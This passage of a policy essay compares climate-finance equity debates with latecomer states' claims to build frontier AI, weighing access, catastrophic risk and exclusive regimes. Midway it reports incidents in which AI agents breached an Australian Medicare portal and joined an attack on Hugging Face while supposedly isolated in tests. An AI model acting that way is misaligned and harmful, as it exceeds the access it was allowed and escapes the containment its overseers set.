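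### Finance promised and delivered

Governments have accepted a weaker form of the idea that rich states should pay for cleaner development elsewhere. The 1992 Convention requires the Annex II states to cover the agreed extra costs that developing countries incur in carrying out their commitments. Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out those commitments will depend on whether they receive the money and technology.

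At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020. *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013–2022* (OECD, 2024) reports that they reached $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021, and first met the goal in 2022, with $115.9 billion. About $22 billion of the 2022 total was private money that public funds had helped to attract.

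Loans made up more than two-thirds of the public money in 2022, and the OECD counts them at face value. If A lends B $100 on easy terms and the repayments are worth $80 in today's money, B has received $20 of help, but the official total rises by $100. The charity Oxfam estimated the real value of the 2022 finance at only $28–35 billion, counting just the subsidy in each loan and discounting projects only partly about climate change. Loans can still be useful, such as for a solar plant that earns enough to repay them. But a bill under Greenhouse Development Rights is meant to relieve the recipient of the cost, and a loan does not do that.

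The promise also didn't specify how much each country would pay. If the Annex I states had split the $100 billion in proportion to their 2020 bills in the book, the American share would have been $42 billion. President Biden's government put its climate finance for 2024 at about $11 billion, a record for the United States. In early 2025, President Trump's government cancelled $4 billion that earlier governments had pledged to the Green Climate Fund, the largest fund set up under the Convention.

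The goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, which states agreed in Baku in 2024, has the same gap. With inflation of 2.5% a year, $300 billion in 2035 would buy what about $229 billion bought in 2024. The parties also called on all public and private sources to raise finance for developing countries to $1.3 trillion a year by 2035, but nobody in particular has to provide it. At the 2025 conference in Belém, they called for efforts to at least triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035, but did not make clear which year's level would be tripled.

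China says it has provided and mobilised 177 billion yuan (about $24.5 billion) for other developing countries since 2016, and presents this as voluntary. Greenhouse Development Rights would have obliged China to pay, while also entitling it to foreign money for some of its own emissions cuts. Neither China nor the developed countries have wanted both parts of that arrangement.

### Mixing climate policy with redistribution

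Posner and Weisbach, who also reject historical responsibility, think a climate treaty is the wrong tool for helping the poor. Rich countries that want to reduce poverty could give aid directly, and a dollar spent on vaccines or cash payments may do more for a poor family than a dollar spent replacing a coal plant. Money given to a poor state may also end up with its elite. Many of the people who gain from lower emissions will live decades from now and may well be richer than today's poor.

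Greenhouse Development Rights partly avoids the objection about elites, because it also charges rich people in poor countries. But it does nothing to ensure that money paid to those countries reaches their poor, so the objection still applies to how governments spend climate finance.

Whether the payments count as redistribution depends on the baseline. Suppose a village could get electricity from a diesel generator for $100 a year, but a climate rule makes it use solar panels that cost $140. If a rich country pays the extra $40, it compensates the village for the cost of the rule and leaves it no better off than without the rule, apart from any benefit to the climate. If the rich country pays the whole $140, the other $100 is aid, and Posner and Weisbach can fairly ask whether the village would rather spend it on something else.

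In *Just Emissions* (2012), Simon Caney objects more broadly to deciding how to divide emissions fairly without considering people's other needs. A family's share of a carbon budget matters because it affects their food, health and work, so it makes little sense to ignore what they already have. Posner and Weisbach could accept this and still prefer separate aid. Their proposal is weaker if the aid never comes, since the poor would then bear the burden of the climate rule without compensation. They can answer that governments unwilling to give aid openly are unlikely to give it through a climate treaty, and the record on climate finance partly supports this.

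They also hold that states will join a treaty only if it leaves them better off than a projection baseline, meaning how they would fare without one. Suppose the $10,000 programme would spare A $5,000 of climate damage and B $12,000. A's bill of $6,382 would then leave it $1,382 worse off than with no treaty, so on their view A would refuse to sign. B would gain $8,382. The two could still agree if A paid $4,000 and B paid $6,000, which would leave A $1,000 and B $6,000 better off than with no treaty.

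Under this compromise, B's poor need not pay anything, because B's nine rich people could cover the $6,000 by paying $667 each, just over 2% of their income. So Posner and Weisbach's condition can rule out the book's formula for dividing the bill and still allow an exemption for poor people. The condition and the exemption conflict when a country has too few rich people to cover the amount that others refuse to pay. A country where everyone earns $3,000, for example, could contribute only by taking money from people below the threshold.

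### Whether the right is to emissions

In *Human Rights Versus Emissions Rights* (2007), the political theorist Tim Hayward argues that people have a right to the means of a decent life, and that a right to emit is only a right to pollute. Caney similarly holds that people need energy, food and shelter, and that someone who can get these without emitting has no further claim to emit. On this view, Shue's subsistence emissions matter only while people cannot subsist without them.

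Shue's position is compatible with much of this. A family that can cook only with kerosene cannot cook if the kerosene is taken away, whatever the right is called. A right to the end therefore includes temporary permission to use the only available means. In later work, Shue stresses that rich countries should make clean energy affordable so that the poor no longer depend on emissions.

Baer and colleagues also side with Hayward and Caney here, despite the name of their method. They once supported contraction and convergence but later concluded that equal emission rights confused a means with the end. The remaining carbon budget was already so small that an equal share of it would not let poor countries develop in the usual way. Their method therefore divides the cost of the transition without setting how much each country physically emits.

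The argument has become more persuasive as clean energy has become cheaper. In 2008, *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* could still say that the only proven way out of poverty involved much higher emissions. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that electricity from new large solar plants cost 90% less in 2023 than in 2010. But most of the cost of a solar plant comes at the start, so plants remain harder to finance in countries with high interest rates, and a substitute that exists in Germany may not yet be available in Malawi.

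A government might also prefer a right to emit because it can use that right without trusting other states. It can burn its own coal or, in a trading system, sell the allowance. A right to clean energy funded by other states is worth only as much as their promise to pay, and by their own count they met the $100 billion promise two years late. A state that had closed its power stations in 2020 in return for that money would have been short of both electricity and money.

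This is a good reason to make a restriction conditional on the substitute arriving, as Article 4.7 of the Convention does in general terms, but not to keep the right to emit once the substitute is reliable and affordable. The equivalent question for a latecomer to AI would be whether using other states' models is an adequate substitute for building its own.

### Why no state has adopted the method

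No government has accepted Greenhouse Development Rights as the basis for its duties. The proposal anticipated this and described the change it would require as politically impossible at the time. The United States would have had to pay far more than Congress had ever considered. Developing countries would have had to give up the principle that they need not pay for cuts, and to let others sort them by wealth. India's government preferred equal emissions per person, a standard that would have favoured India for its low average emissions without separately counting those of its rich citizens.

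The authors answer that the method is useful as a benchmark even if no treaty includes it. A coalition of campaign groups used it this way in *Fair Shares* (2015), a review of states' pledges before the Paris conference. The review found that the American and European pledges each came to about a fifth of a fair share, while most of the developing countries it examined had pledged at least roughly theirs. A government can owe a share that it refuses to pay, so such refusals don't show that the calculations are wrong.

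The Paris Agreement is more damaging to the book's other argument, that poor countries would never commit to deep cuts unless a climate regime clearly protected their development. Baer and colleagues wrote that this practical argument was their real justification. In 2015 nearly all poor countries made pledges under the agreement without any such guarantee. Baer and colleagues can reply that the pledges were too weak for the 2°C goal, so the kind of commitment they had in mind has still not happened.

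Many developing countries also promised larger emissions cuts if they received foreign money. This gives their governments some of the protection the method was meant to provide. A family below the threshold shares that protection only if its government keeps the poor from bearing the cost of the unconditional cuts, which the Paris Agreement does not require.

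## What governments and authors now claim for AI

Governments have made much vaguer demands over AI than Greenhouse Development Rights made over climate, and most began only recently. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

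A government that objects to being left out of AI may want any of four things.

| Claim | Governments making it in September 2026 | What it asks of other states |
|---|---|---|
| To build frontier models | No clear example | Leave frontier development open to every state |
| To build national models of any kind | India | Leave each state free to train its own models |
| To have access to AI and its benefits | Bangladesh, DR Congo, South Korea | Share technology, skills or money |
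| To help write the rules | Barbados, DR Congo, Pakistan, South Africa | Negotiate where every state has a seat |

A rule can meet one of these demands without meeting another. For example, a project that monopolised frontier AI but sold cheap services to everyone could fully meet the demand for access while leaving most states with no models of their own and no say in the rules.

### Claims by states without frontier AI

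*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements by eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers. India came closest to claiming a right to build. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models. The news agency IANS reported in *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) that he said countries should decide which models to develop instead of all following a single path. Taken literally, that includes frontier models, but he tied the choice to each country's own goals, and a country can meet many of those with a modest model that works well in its own languages.

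A limit on training compute would affect the two claims differently. Suppose a treaty bars training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a national project has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. The project could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days and would need 289 days to reach the limit, so the treaty would restrict it very little. If better algorithms later made smaller runs dangerous and the parties lowered the limit to 10²⁴ FLOP, the project would reach it in three days. India's claim would then conflict with the treaty even if India had no interest in frontier models.

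India has also kept this claim separate from the right to development. *India and UN Peacekeeping*, a page from India's Permanent Mission to the UN that includes the country's priorities for the session, lists the right to development under human rights. AI is a separate item, with national sovereignty among its principles. This matters because people can hold a right to development, whereas sovereignty belongs to the state.

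Pakistan was more concerned with who decides. Speaking at the UN Security Council on 23 September, its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his argument that if a few states set the pace and hold others back through restrictions, existing divides will widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion. He wanted UN forums in which every state could take part.

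A universal limit negotiated in such a forum would address most of this complaint, even if it meant that Pakistan could never build a frontier model, but an exclusive AI regime would not, however generously it shared the benefits. Pakistan could also make a broader argument. *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*, from its Permanent Mission to the UN in Geneva, endorses a Chinese-led statement and refers to a right of all states to peaceful uses of science and technology. That right might cover frontier AI, but Dar does not rely on it in Geo News's account of his speech.

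Bangladesh's prime minister asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". DR Congo asked for both practical help and a say in the rules. Its prime minister backed a fund to build poorer countries' capacity. Its foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users", as Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports. She also objected to developing countries being given standards they had not properly helped to write.

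Being more than a user could mean something short of building frontier models, such as adapting other people's models or running data centres. In IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026), Malaysia's foreign minister is a little more specific, saying that the global South cannot just host data centres while others make the decisions, and that its countries should be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets".

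Nigeria's statement was the most hostile to restrictions. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice President Kashim Shettima, who then listed healthcare, education, agriculture and government among the things AI could transform. A state could pursue all of these with models that others had trained. Dunya News cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions, or roughly 0.4% a year. The World Bank says that developing countries first need to close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills, and does not name the lack of a frontier AI company as one of these gaps.

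None of the eleven governments expressly claims a right to build frontier AI in the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote. This is weak evidence that they would accept a ban on building it, because few of them could afford a frontier model now and no treaty in force forbids them from building one. In the climate dispute, Agarwal and Narain published their defence of poor countries' emissions in 1991, the year governments began negotiating the Convention. Latecomers to AI may likewise make a stronger claim once somebody proposes a limit that would bind them.

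### The United States, China and the Nordic appeal

The United States rejects the demand for shared rules. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had just called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

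American officials have also argued against the national self-sufficiency that some governments want. In IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg criticises the belief that countries should build and control every layer of the technology at home. He proposes "innovation sovereignty" instead, which means creating the conditions for companies and researchers to contribute to breakthroughs in partnership with other free-market economies. A country may ignore this advice, but it would still need advanced chips, and American export controls help determine who can buy them.

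The American position therefore leaves latecomers free to build frontier AI without giving them the means. This gives them more formal freedom than a treaty that banned them from trying, but a state that could not get the chips either way is little better off.

China has made the broadest claim to a right to develop AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and it opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. These statements make no exception for frontier models, so a latecomer could cite them against an exclusive AI regime. China is also "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

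China already has frontier developers, however, and its most immediate complaint is about American limits on chips. An equal right to develop AI would support that complaint even if it did nothing for Bangladesh. China has offered other states something more concrete in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Pakistan joined as a founding member. The Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the two states with frontier developers can evidently agree on some things without other states.

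Some latecomers want tighter controls on frontier AI. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards. They also asked governments to explore setting up an international institution. According to the Norwegian government, 22 leaders supported the appeal at its launch. The tests would at first apply mainly to American and Chinese companies.

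AI restrictions could later burden newcomers more. If testing costs $20 million per model, it adds 1% to the cost of a $2 billion model and 50% to the cost of a $40 million one. Exempting models below a certain size would protect most national projects, but a country trying to reach the frontier on a small budget would still pay proportionately more than the companies already there.

### Borrowing from climate law

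UN Secretary-General António Guterres compared the AI debate with climate change in September and said that developing countries should have an equal voice in both. His comparison was about who takes part in decisions, but a few authors have also borrowed climate policy's idea that states should have different duties.

The most detailed borrowing is in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from universities and from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. It is therefore not a statement of Chinese government policy, although it shares much of that policy's language.

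Its chapter on inclusiveness aims to safeguard "the rights of all countries to equally develop and utilize AI". It reports that Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and that AI chips often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost developed countries, relative to income per person. The chapter proposes controlled technology transfer, long-term training and special development funds. It also proposes tying some debt relief to a country's success in building its AI capacity.

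They complain that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens but have hardly any influence on decisions. They propose basing each country's responsibilities on its level of development, technical capacity and "governance foundation", which roughly means how well it is equipped to regulate. Leading developers would be responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models. In the appendix, they cite CBDR and the WTO's special treatment of developing countries as precedents for this division of duties.

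They give no weights for the three criteria, and the weights would matter most for China. Suppose three states divide a cost of 100 for testing frontier models. If they divide it according to development, measured by income per person, a rich AI leader pays 80, a middle-income AI power 14 and a poor latecomer 6. If they use computing capacity instead, the three pay 70, 28 and 2. The middle-income power can halve its bill by persuading the others to base the shares on development, much as large emerging economies have preferred to call themselves developing countries in the climate talks.

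The World Internet Conference's criteria cover only countries' current circumstances. They omit past contribution, which the International Court of Justice included for climate. Making leading developers responsible for frontier models comes close to a rule based on current contribution, but it creates no obligation for earlier work.

The omission may matter less than it would for climate. If global use of training compute grows fourfold every year, the latest year accounts for about three-quarters of all the compute ever used, so each state's share of total use to date is close to its share of current use. The omission would matter more if states wanted compensation for a particular accident, or for profits companies made before restrictions began.

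The authors also want governments to be able to suspend hazardous research and restrict the spread of technology in an emergency. If a latecomer's first frontier project looked dangerous, those powers would conflict with its equal right to develop AI, and the authors give no rule for deciding which should prevail.

*Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2022) applies CBDR to a different burden, the greenhouse gases that AI itself causes. Ray, a researcher at the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, recommends overhauling the principle for this purpose. Each country's contribution is easier to measure here because data centres' emissions can be counted in tonnes, at least where operators disclose their energy use. Ray finds that they often do not. The United States had 39.5% of the data centre zones of four large cloud companies. Under this proposal, a country with many data centres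 might owe more for their emissions, but it would not have to stop building frontier models or let other countries build them.

*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) starts from human rights and cites CBDR as a major example of how international law allows for countries' different starting positions. A poor state cannot provide health care or social security to the same extent as a rich one, so its legal obligation is to realise those rights progressively. This use of the principle rests on capability, so it can excuse a state for doing less than others but does not by itself entitle it to build what others have built.

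### Which claims have a basis in law

The claim to share in AI's benefits has the firmest legal basis. As Kriebitz and colleagues point out, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights builds on this. The Covenant binds the states that have ratified it, including China and India, but the United States has signed but not ratified it. It gives individuals a general right, mainly against their own governments, and does not regulate what a foreign company charges for a model.

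More specific promises about access are policy rather than law. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, declared that AI's promise is best realised when humanity shares the benefits. eNCA's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) notes that the declaration highlighted voluntary, non-binding initiatives.

The right to development is weaker in law than the right to share in science, and Kriebitz and colleagues call it "more contested" than cultural rights. The 1986 UN declaration on the right is not binding, though governments reaffirmed the right at a world conference in 1993. Article 22 of the African Charter is binding, but only on African states that have ratified it, and it gives the right to peoples. Nigeria therefore could not use it to sue the United States over access to chips.

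In claiming a right to national models, India is mostly asserting a freedom it already has. States may generally do what no rule of international law forbids, so India needs no special right to train a model at home. That freedom does not oblige anyone to sell India chips, and India could give it up in a treaty.

States already have a legal say over treaties, which normally bind only those that join. They have much less say over Security Council decisions. France, which convened the September briefing, argued that frontier AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes expertise for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain. If the Council ever imposed limits, they would bind 178 of the UN's 193 members without giving them a vote, though an American veto makes this unlikely for now. Every member can take part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met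 in Geneva in 2026, but it cannot make binding rules.

The remarks about paranoia and globalist schemes are rhetoric because they show whether a government supports or opposes restrictions, but not what it wants other governments to do. Warnings that a digital divide could become an AI divide are also rhetoric unless a government attaches a request, as Bangladesh did when it asked for technology transfer and affordable access.

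No treaty explicitly gives states a right to build frontier AI. The closest statements are in China's initiative and the World Internet Conference's proposal. Both declare that all countries may develop AI equally, without mentioning frontier AI, and neither is binding. A latecomer claiming such a right would have to derive it from something more general, such as the right to development.

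## Deciding whether a right to develop covers frontier AI

If a right to develop protects emissions only where people have no other way to meet their needs, by the same reasoning it covers training a frontier model only where people cannot meet their needs with models that others have trained. Few latecomers could meet that condition today. But AI differs from carbon in several ways, some of which help the latecomers' case.

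### How the dangers differ

People burn fossil fuels for energy, and the carbon dioxide is a by-product. A family that replaces a kerosene lamp with a solar one still has light, without the emissions. A frontier developer, however, wants the capability itself, which is often what makes the model dangerous. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes how Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, reportedly found and exploited unknown flaws in every major web browser tested. People can use that skill to repair a browser or to break into one. Developers can restrict who uses such a model, but they can't replace it with one that has the skill without the danger. A limit on capability therefore takes away something useful, even when the limit is justified.

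The harms also add up differently. At about 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, a poor state that emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for ten years warms the planet by 0.000045°C. Exempting it does other states almost no harm, at least until many such states grow at once. Suppose that five companies are training frontier models, and that each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next decade. The chance that at least one does is 4.9%. A sixth company with the same chance raises it to 5.9%, whether its home state is rich or poor, so exempting a latecomer could add about as much risk as exempting a leader. A newcomer's early models would probably be less dangerous because they would trail the frontier, but the newcomer would not need an exemption to train them if the limit were set at the frontier.

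Some of AI's dangers are more like carbon's, in that they accumulate and a small developer adds little to them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes these accumulative systemic risks, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power, from decisive ones. It reserves the word "existential" for a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Payment, the climate regime's usual remedy, fails for existential risks. A state that emits too much can pay for flood defences or for emissions cuts elsewhere, but no payment can compensate people for their extinction.

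Latecomers to AI also have less bargaining power. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, finds no climate parallel for the concentration of advanced computing in a few countries, and thinks that India, Russia and Brazil are unlikely ever to matter as much in AI as they do in emissions. India could demand concessions for joining a climate treaty because its coal plants could defeat the treaty's purpose. A state that cannot build frontier AI lacks that leverage, though a few latecomers could withhold something chipmakers need. A Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the World Bank reports that DR Congo mined 52% of the world's tantalum, a metal used in those chips, in 2025. For most other latecomers, what developing countries won in the climate talks is a poor guide to what they could win in talks over AI.

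### What past AI development uses up

Each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted leaves less of a fixed budget for everyone else, whereas an early AI model can help later developers, who learn from it. According to the World Bank, processing a million tokens (the fragments of text that models work with) with a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later. Companies and public institutes have also released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. A latecomer in 2026 therefore gets much of what the leaders had to pay for at low cost or for free.

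The leaders may still have used up the chance to catch up. Skilled people, investors and companies tend to go where others already are. According to figures in the same World Bank report, which exclude China, the United States had a net gain of about 197 leading AI researchers and inventors a month between 2011 and 2024, while India had a net loss of about 200. The cost of the hardware in leading AI supercomputers has been growing 1.9-fold a year. The hardware in Colossus, an American machine that was the most expensive in the world in June 2025, cost more than $7 billion. If that trend continued for five years, the hardware needed to match the leading machine would cost about $173 billion. A five-year restriction on latecomers could therefore shut them out permanently if the leaders kept building during it.

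Markets are a weaker example. A company with many users has more data and money for improving its models, but the top-performing model has changed several times since early 2025. The leading models still come from the same few countries.

The nearest equivalent of a carbon budget is the amount of risk people will tolerate. Suppose they would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe a year from all AI together, and three existing developers account for 0.3% each. A fourth that is just as careful would push the total over the limit. Unlike carbon dioxide, however, the risk from a year that passes safely does not accumulate, except through models and methods that people keep using. The leaders' risky training in 2024 therefore need not reduce the risk allowed to a newcomer in 2027. If the leaders retired their most dangerous systems, the total risk would fall, much as methane leaves the atmosphere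 while carbon dioxide stays. Open-weight models are an exception, because nobody can recall them.

A latecomer's complaint is therefore mainly about the room the leaders occupy now. A treaty that let them keep their 0.9% because they already had it would be grandfathering. Bovens's defence of grandfathering would be hard to apply here, since its premise is that early use harmed nobody and left enough for others.

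### Responsibility for past AI development

The usual objections to charging anyone for old emissions have little force against AI developers. The companies still exist, and nearly everyone who worked on their models is alive. They also cannot claim they were unaware of the risk, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But there is not yet a large, measured harm to charge them for.

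In 2026, developers' own systems began to cause smaller incidents. In June, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of this until September, the magazine Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed four similar cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).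 Its models entered real external systems during tests because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

Nobody had asked Australians whether they accepted this risk, and Australia has no frontier developer whose profits might make up for it. The incidents are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but they show that some of the best-funded developers could not always keep their agents inside a test. This counts against the leaders and also against adding more developers, since a newcomer with less money for security may do no better.

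It is easy to tell who was responsible for each of these incidents. Australia knows whose agent entered its portal and could seek a remedy from that company without a formula for dividing responsibility. Climate negotiators argue about shares of responsibility because nobody can say whose carbon dioxide caused a particular flood.

A formula would be more useful when developers contribute to harm only indirectly. In December 2025, hackers used Anthropic's Claude to attack Mexican government agencies and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. The hackers deserve most of the blame, but developers as a group have made such attacks easier and so raised the cost of defence everywhere. Poor states can't easily afford this. The World Bank counts more than 500 computer security response teams in high-income countries, while only six low-income countries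 have one in the international forum for such teams.

Developers' home states could pay into a fund for these defences in proportion to their companies' spending on frontier training. If the fund needed $1 billion a year and American companies accounted for 80% of that spending worldwide, the United States would pay $800 million. The money would pay for response teams and safer government systems in states such as Bangladesh. This funding would not give Bangladesh a right to train a frontier model, just as compensation for flood damage does not give an island state a right to burn coal.

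### The case for a right to build

Because states are formally equal, a latecomer can argue that no state may keep for itself what it forbids to others. On this view, every state starts out free to build frontier AI, and anyone who wants a limit must justify it to each of them. UN members have accepted a similar principle for procedure. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes their 2024 Global Digital Compact, which refers to "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries".

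But representation only determines who takes part in a decision. States with equal votes could ban frontier AI everywhere, and they would still be equal because none of them would have a right to build it. Equal standing is therefore an argument for applying the same rule to every state, and it supports a state's right to build frontier AI only if some other state has that right.

Latecomers can also argue that those who build the technology will get most of the money. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, assumes that AI will drive growth in rich countries and asks what poor countries should do. He expects poor countries to get a relatively small boost from the first wave, which automates mental work, and most of the later gains to go to whoever owns the robots. However, he advises helping local firms acquire AI-enhanced machines, which they could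 do without training a frontier model. A claim to share in the gains can also be met with money, though, as with climate finance, it may arrive late or not at all.

The best evidence for a right to build frontier AI is that other states can withdraw access to theirs. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States" (quoted in The Business Times, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models*, 2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Two weeks later, the government let it supply some "trusted" American companies (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). The controls ended nearly three weeks after the order, once Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards.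 A clinic in Nairobi that depended on one of these models would have lost it overnight, even though neither the clinic nor Kenya had done anything wrong.

A right to build would not have helped the clinic, because training a replacement model takes months and the same government controls exports of the chips. The clinic would have needed a second supplier. Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the order was hard to sustain because comparable models remained available elsewhere. An exclusive AI regime with a single legal project would remove those alternatives. The June order is therefore a good argument against relying on one supplier, or creating a regime that leaves only one, but a weaker argument for letting every state build.

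### The case against

Nobody has a right to expose strangers to a serious chance of death without their consent, and a government does not gain that right by wanting to develop its economy. Subsistence emissions are easy to excuse partly because each family emits so little, but that reason does not apply to a frontier AI project with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if the project belongs to a poor state.

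A latecomer can reply that the United States and China already allow their companies to do this. If the risk is too high for a sixth developer, it may well be too high for the first five. The latecomer can also dispute the 1%. If the true figure is one in a million, a ban would look more like protecting a market. But uncertainty about the figure does not help the latecomer much, since it could also be higher, and the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to either level.

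The case against also relies on evidence that people can benefit from AI without building it. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that AI could make 16.2% of jobs in developing countries meaningfully more productive, against 18.7% in high-income countries. In Ghana, pupils used a mathematics tutor called Rori, which works by text message on basic phones. They gained nearly a full year of learning from two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, at about $5 per pupil. At that rate, the $7 billion of hardware in Colossus would pay for tutoring 1.4 billion pupils, though they would still need phones and a signal.

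Building AI is far more expensive than using it. The World Bank projects that the five largest American data-centre companies will spend $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. David Grigorian argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Center for Global Development, 2026) that indebted governments have little room for costly AI industrial policies but can still afford to use AI.

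The gains from using AI are less certain than Rori suggests. The World Bank concedes that definitive evidence that AI speeds up growth or improves services at scale is hard to find. In Kenya, an AI assistant for small businesses helped only those that were already doing well. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many lab tests. A frontier developer in Lagos would solve that problem only if it used Nigerian data, which could also be used to adapt an existing model. The gains from using AI can't be compared well with the gains from building it, because China is the only developing country with frontier developers, and its growth has many other causes.

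Latecomers can answer that using AI should be a stage on the way to building it. The World Bank recommends that developing countries adopt AI, adapt it and then advance it, although it considers frontier models unrealistic for most of them in the near future. Malaysian companies assembled and tested chips for decades before one of them launched a locally designed AI chip in 2025. A permanent ban on frontier training would remove the last stage. That loss would matter to the few states that might reach it, such as India, and much less to the poorest.

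It is also hard to call a frontier model a subsistence good, since people managed without one until a few years ago. But that was once true of electricity too, and needs can change as society does. The most plausible need for a frontier model is defence against cyberattacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares the best open-weight model with the best closed models. A finance ministry that protects its tax records with an open-weight model may face attackers who have a better one. But the ministry only needs to use a current model, not to have trained it.

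### Whether the leaders accept the same limit

All of these arguments depend partly on what the leading states do. In the table, the leaders either stop at the same capability level as everyone else or continue past it while latecomers stop.

| Argument | Leaders stop too | Leaders continue |
|---|---|---|
| States have equal standing | Supports the limit | Counts against the limit |
| First movers keep the gains | Weaker, since the lead stops growing | Stronger, since the lead keeps growing |
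| Others can withdraw access | Still a concern for existing models | A greater concern, since users fall further behind |
| Nobody may impose catastrophic risk | Applies to everyone | Applies to the leaders as well |
| Access is enough for development | Plausible at a fixed level of access | Plausible only if access keeps improving |
| A frontier model is not a subsistence good | Holds | Holds, with a stronger claim to current models for defence |

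Equal standing supports a latecomer's claim to build frontier AI if the leaders continue, because the leaders are then the ones asking for special treatment. But if everyone stops, equal standing counts against a latecomer that insists on building, since it is asking for something no other state has.

Five leading companies that together impose a 4.9% risk are doing something they have no right to do, but this does not entitle a sixth to add another percentage point. A latecomer could claim self-defence against the leaders' models only if building its own made its people safer, and a model that trails the leaders' may just add to the danger. The leaders do lose the standing to complain, because they cannot present their own restraint as an example to follow, but they can still truthfully say that the latecomer's project is dangerous.

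Leaders could reply that an exclusive regime is safer than either unrestricted development or a ban that someone breaks. Suppose the five companies merged into one project with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk to everyone, including latecomers, would fall from 4.9% to 1%, even though the leaders were still building. A universal ban would cut the risk to zero if everyone obeyed it, but if one company secretly broke it and worked in haste, the risk might be 3%. On these numbers, latecomers have good reason to prefer the exclusive project to the broken ban.

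This defence justifies keeping the number of projects small, but it does not explain why the leaders should own the project or keep its profits. Equal standing and first movers' gains count most strongly against those parts of an exclusive regime. The merged project might also be less careful than its founders promise, since it would have no competitor to expose its mistakes.

So a latecomer has no right to build a dangerous model, whether or not the leaders stop building them. If the leaders stop, it can fairly ask for access to existing models and help using them. If they continue, it can also ask for access that keeps pace with the frontier, a share of the gains and a say in how the leaders limit the risk.

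### A guaranteed minimum of access and capacity

Greenhouse Development Rights protected people below an income threshold instead of protecting emissions. An equivalent for AI would guarantee everyone a minimum level of access and the capacity to use it, but not the right to train frontier models. Kriebitz and colleagues point to a possible moral basis in scholarship on states' duty to support one another, with special consideration for those that start from weaker positions.

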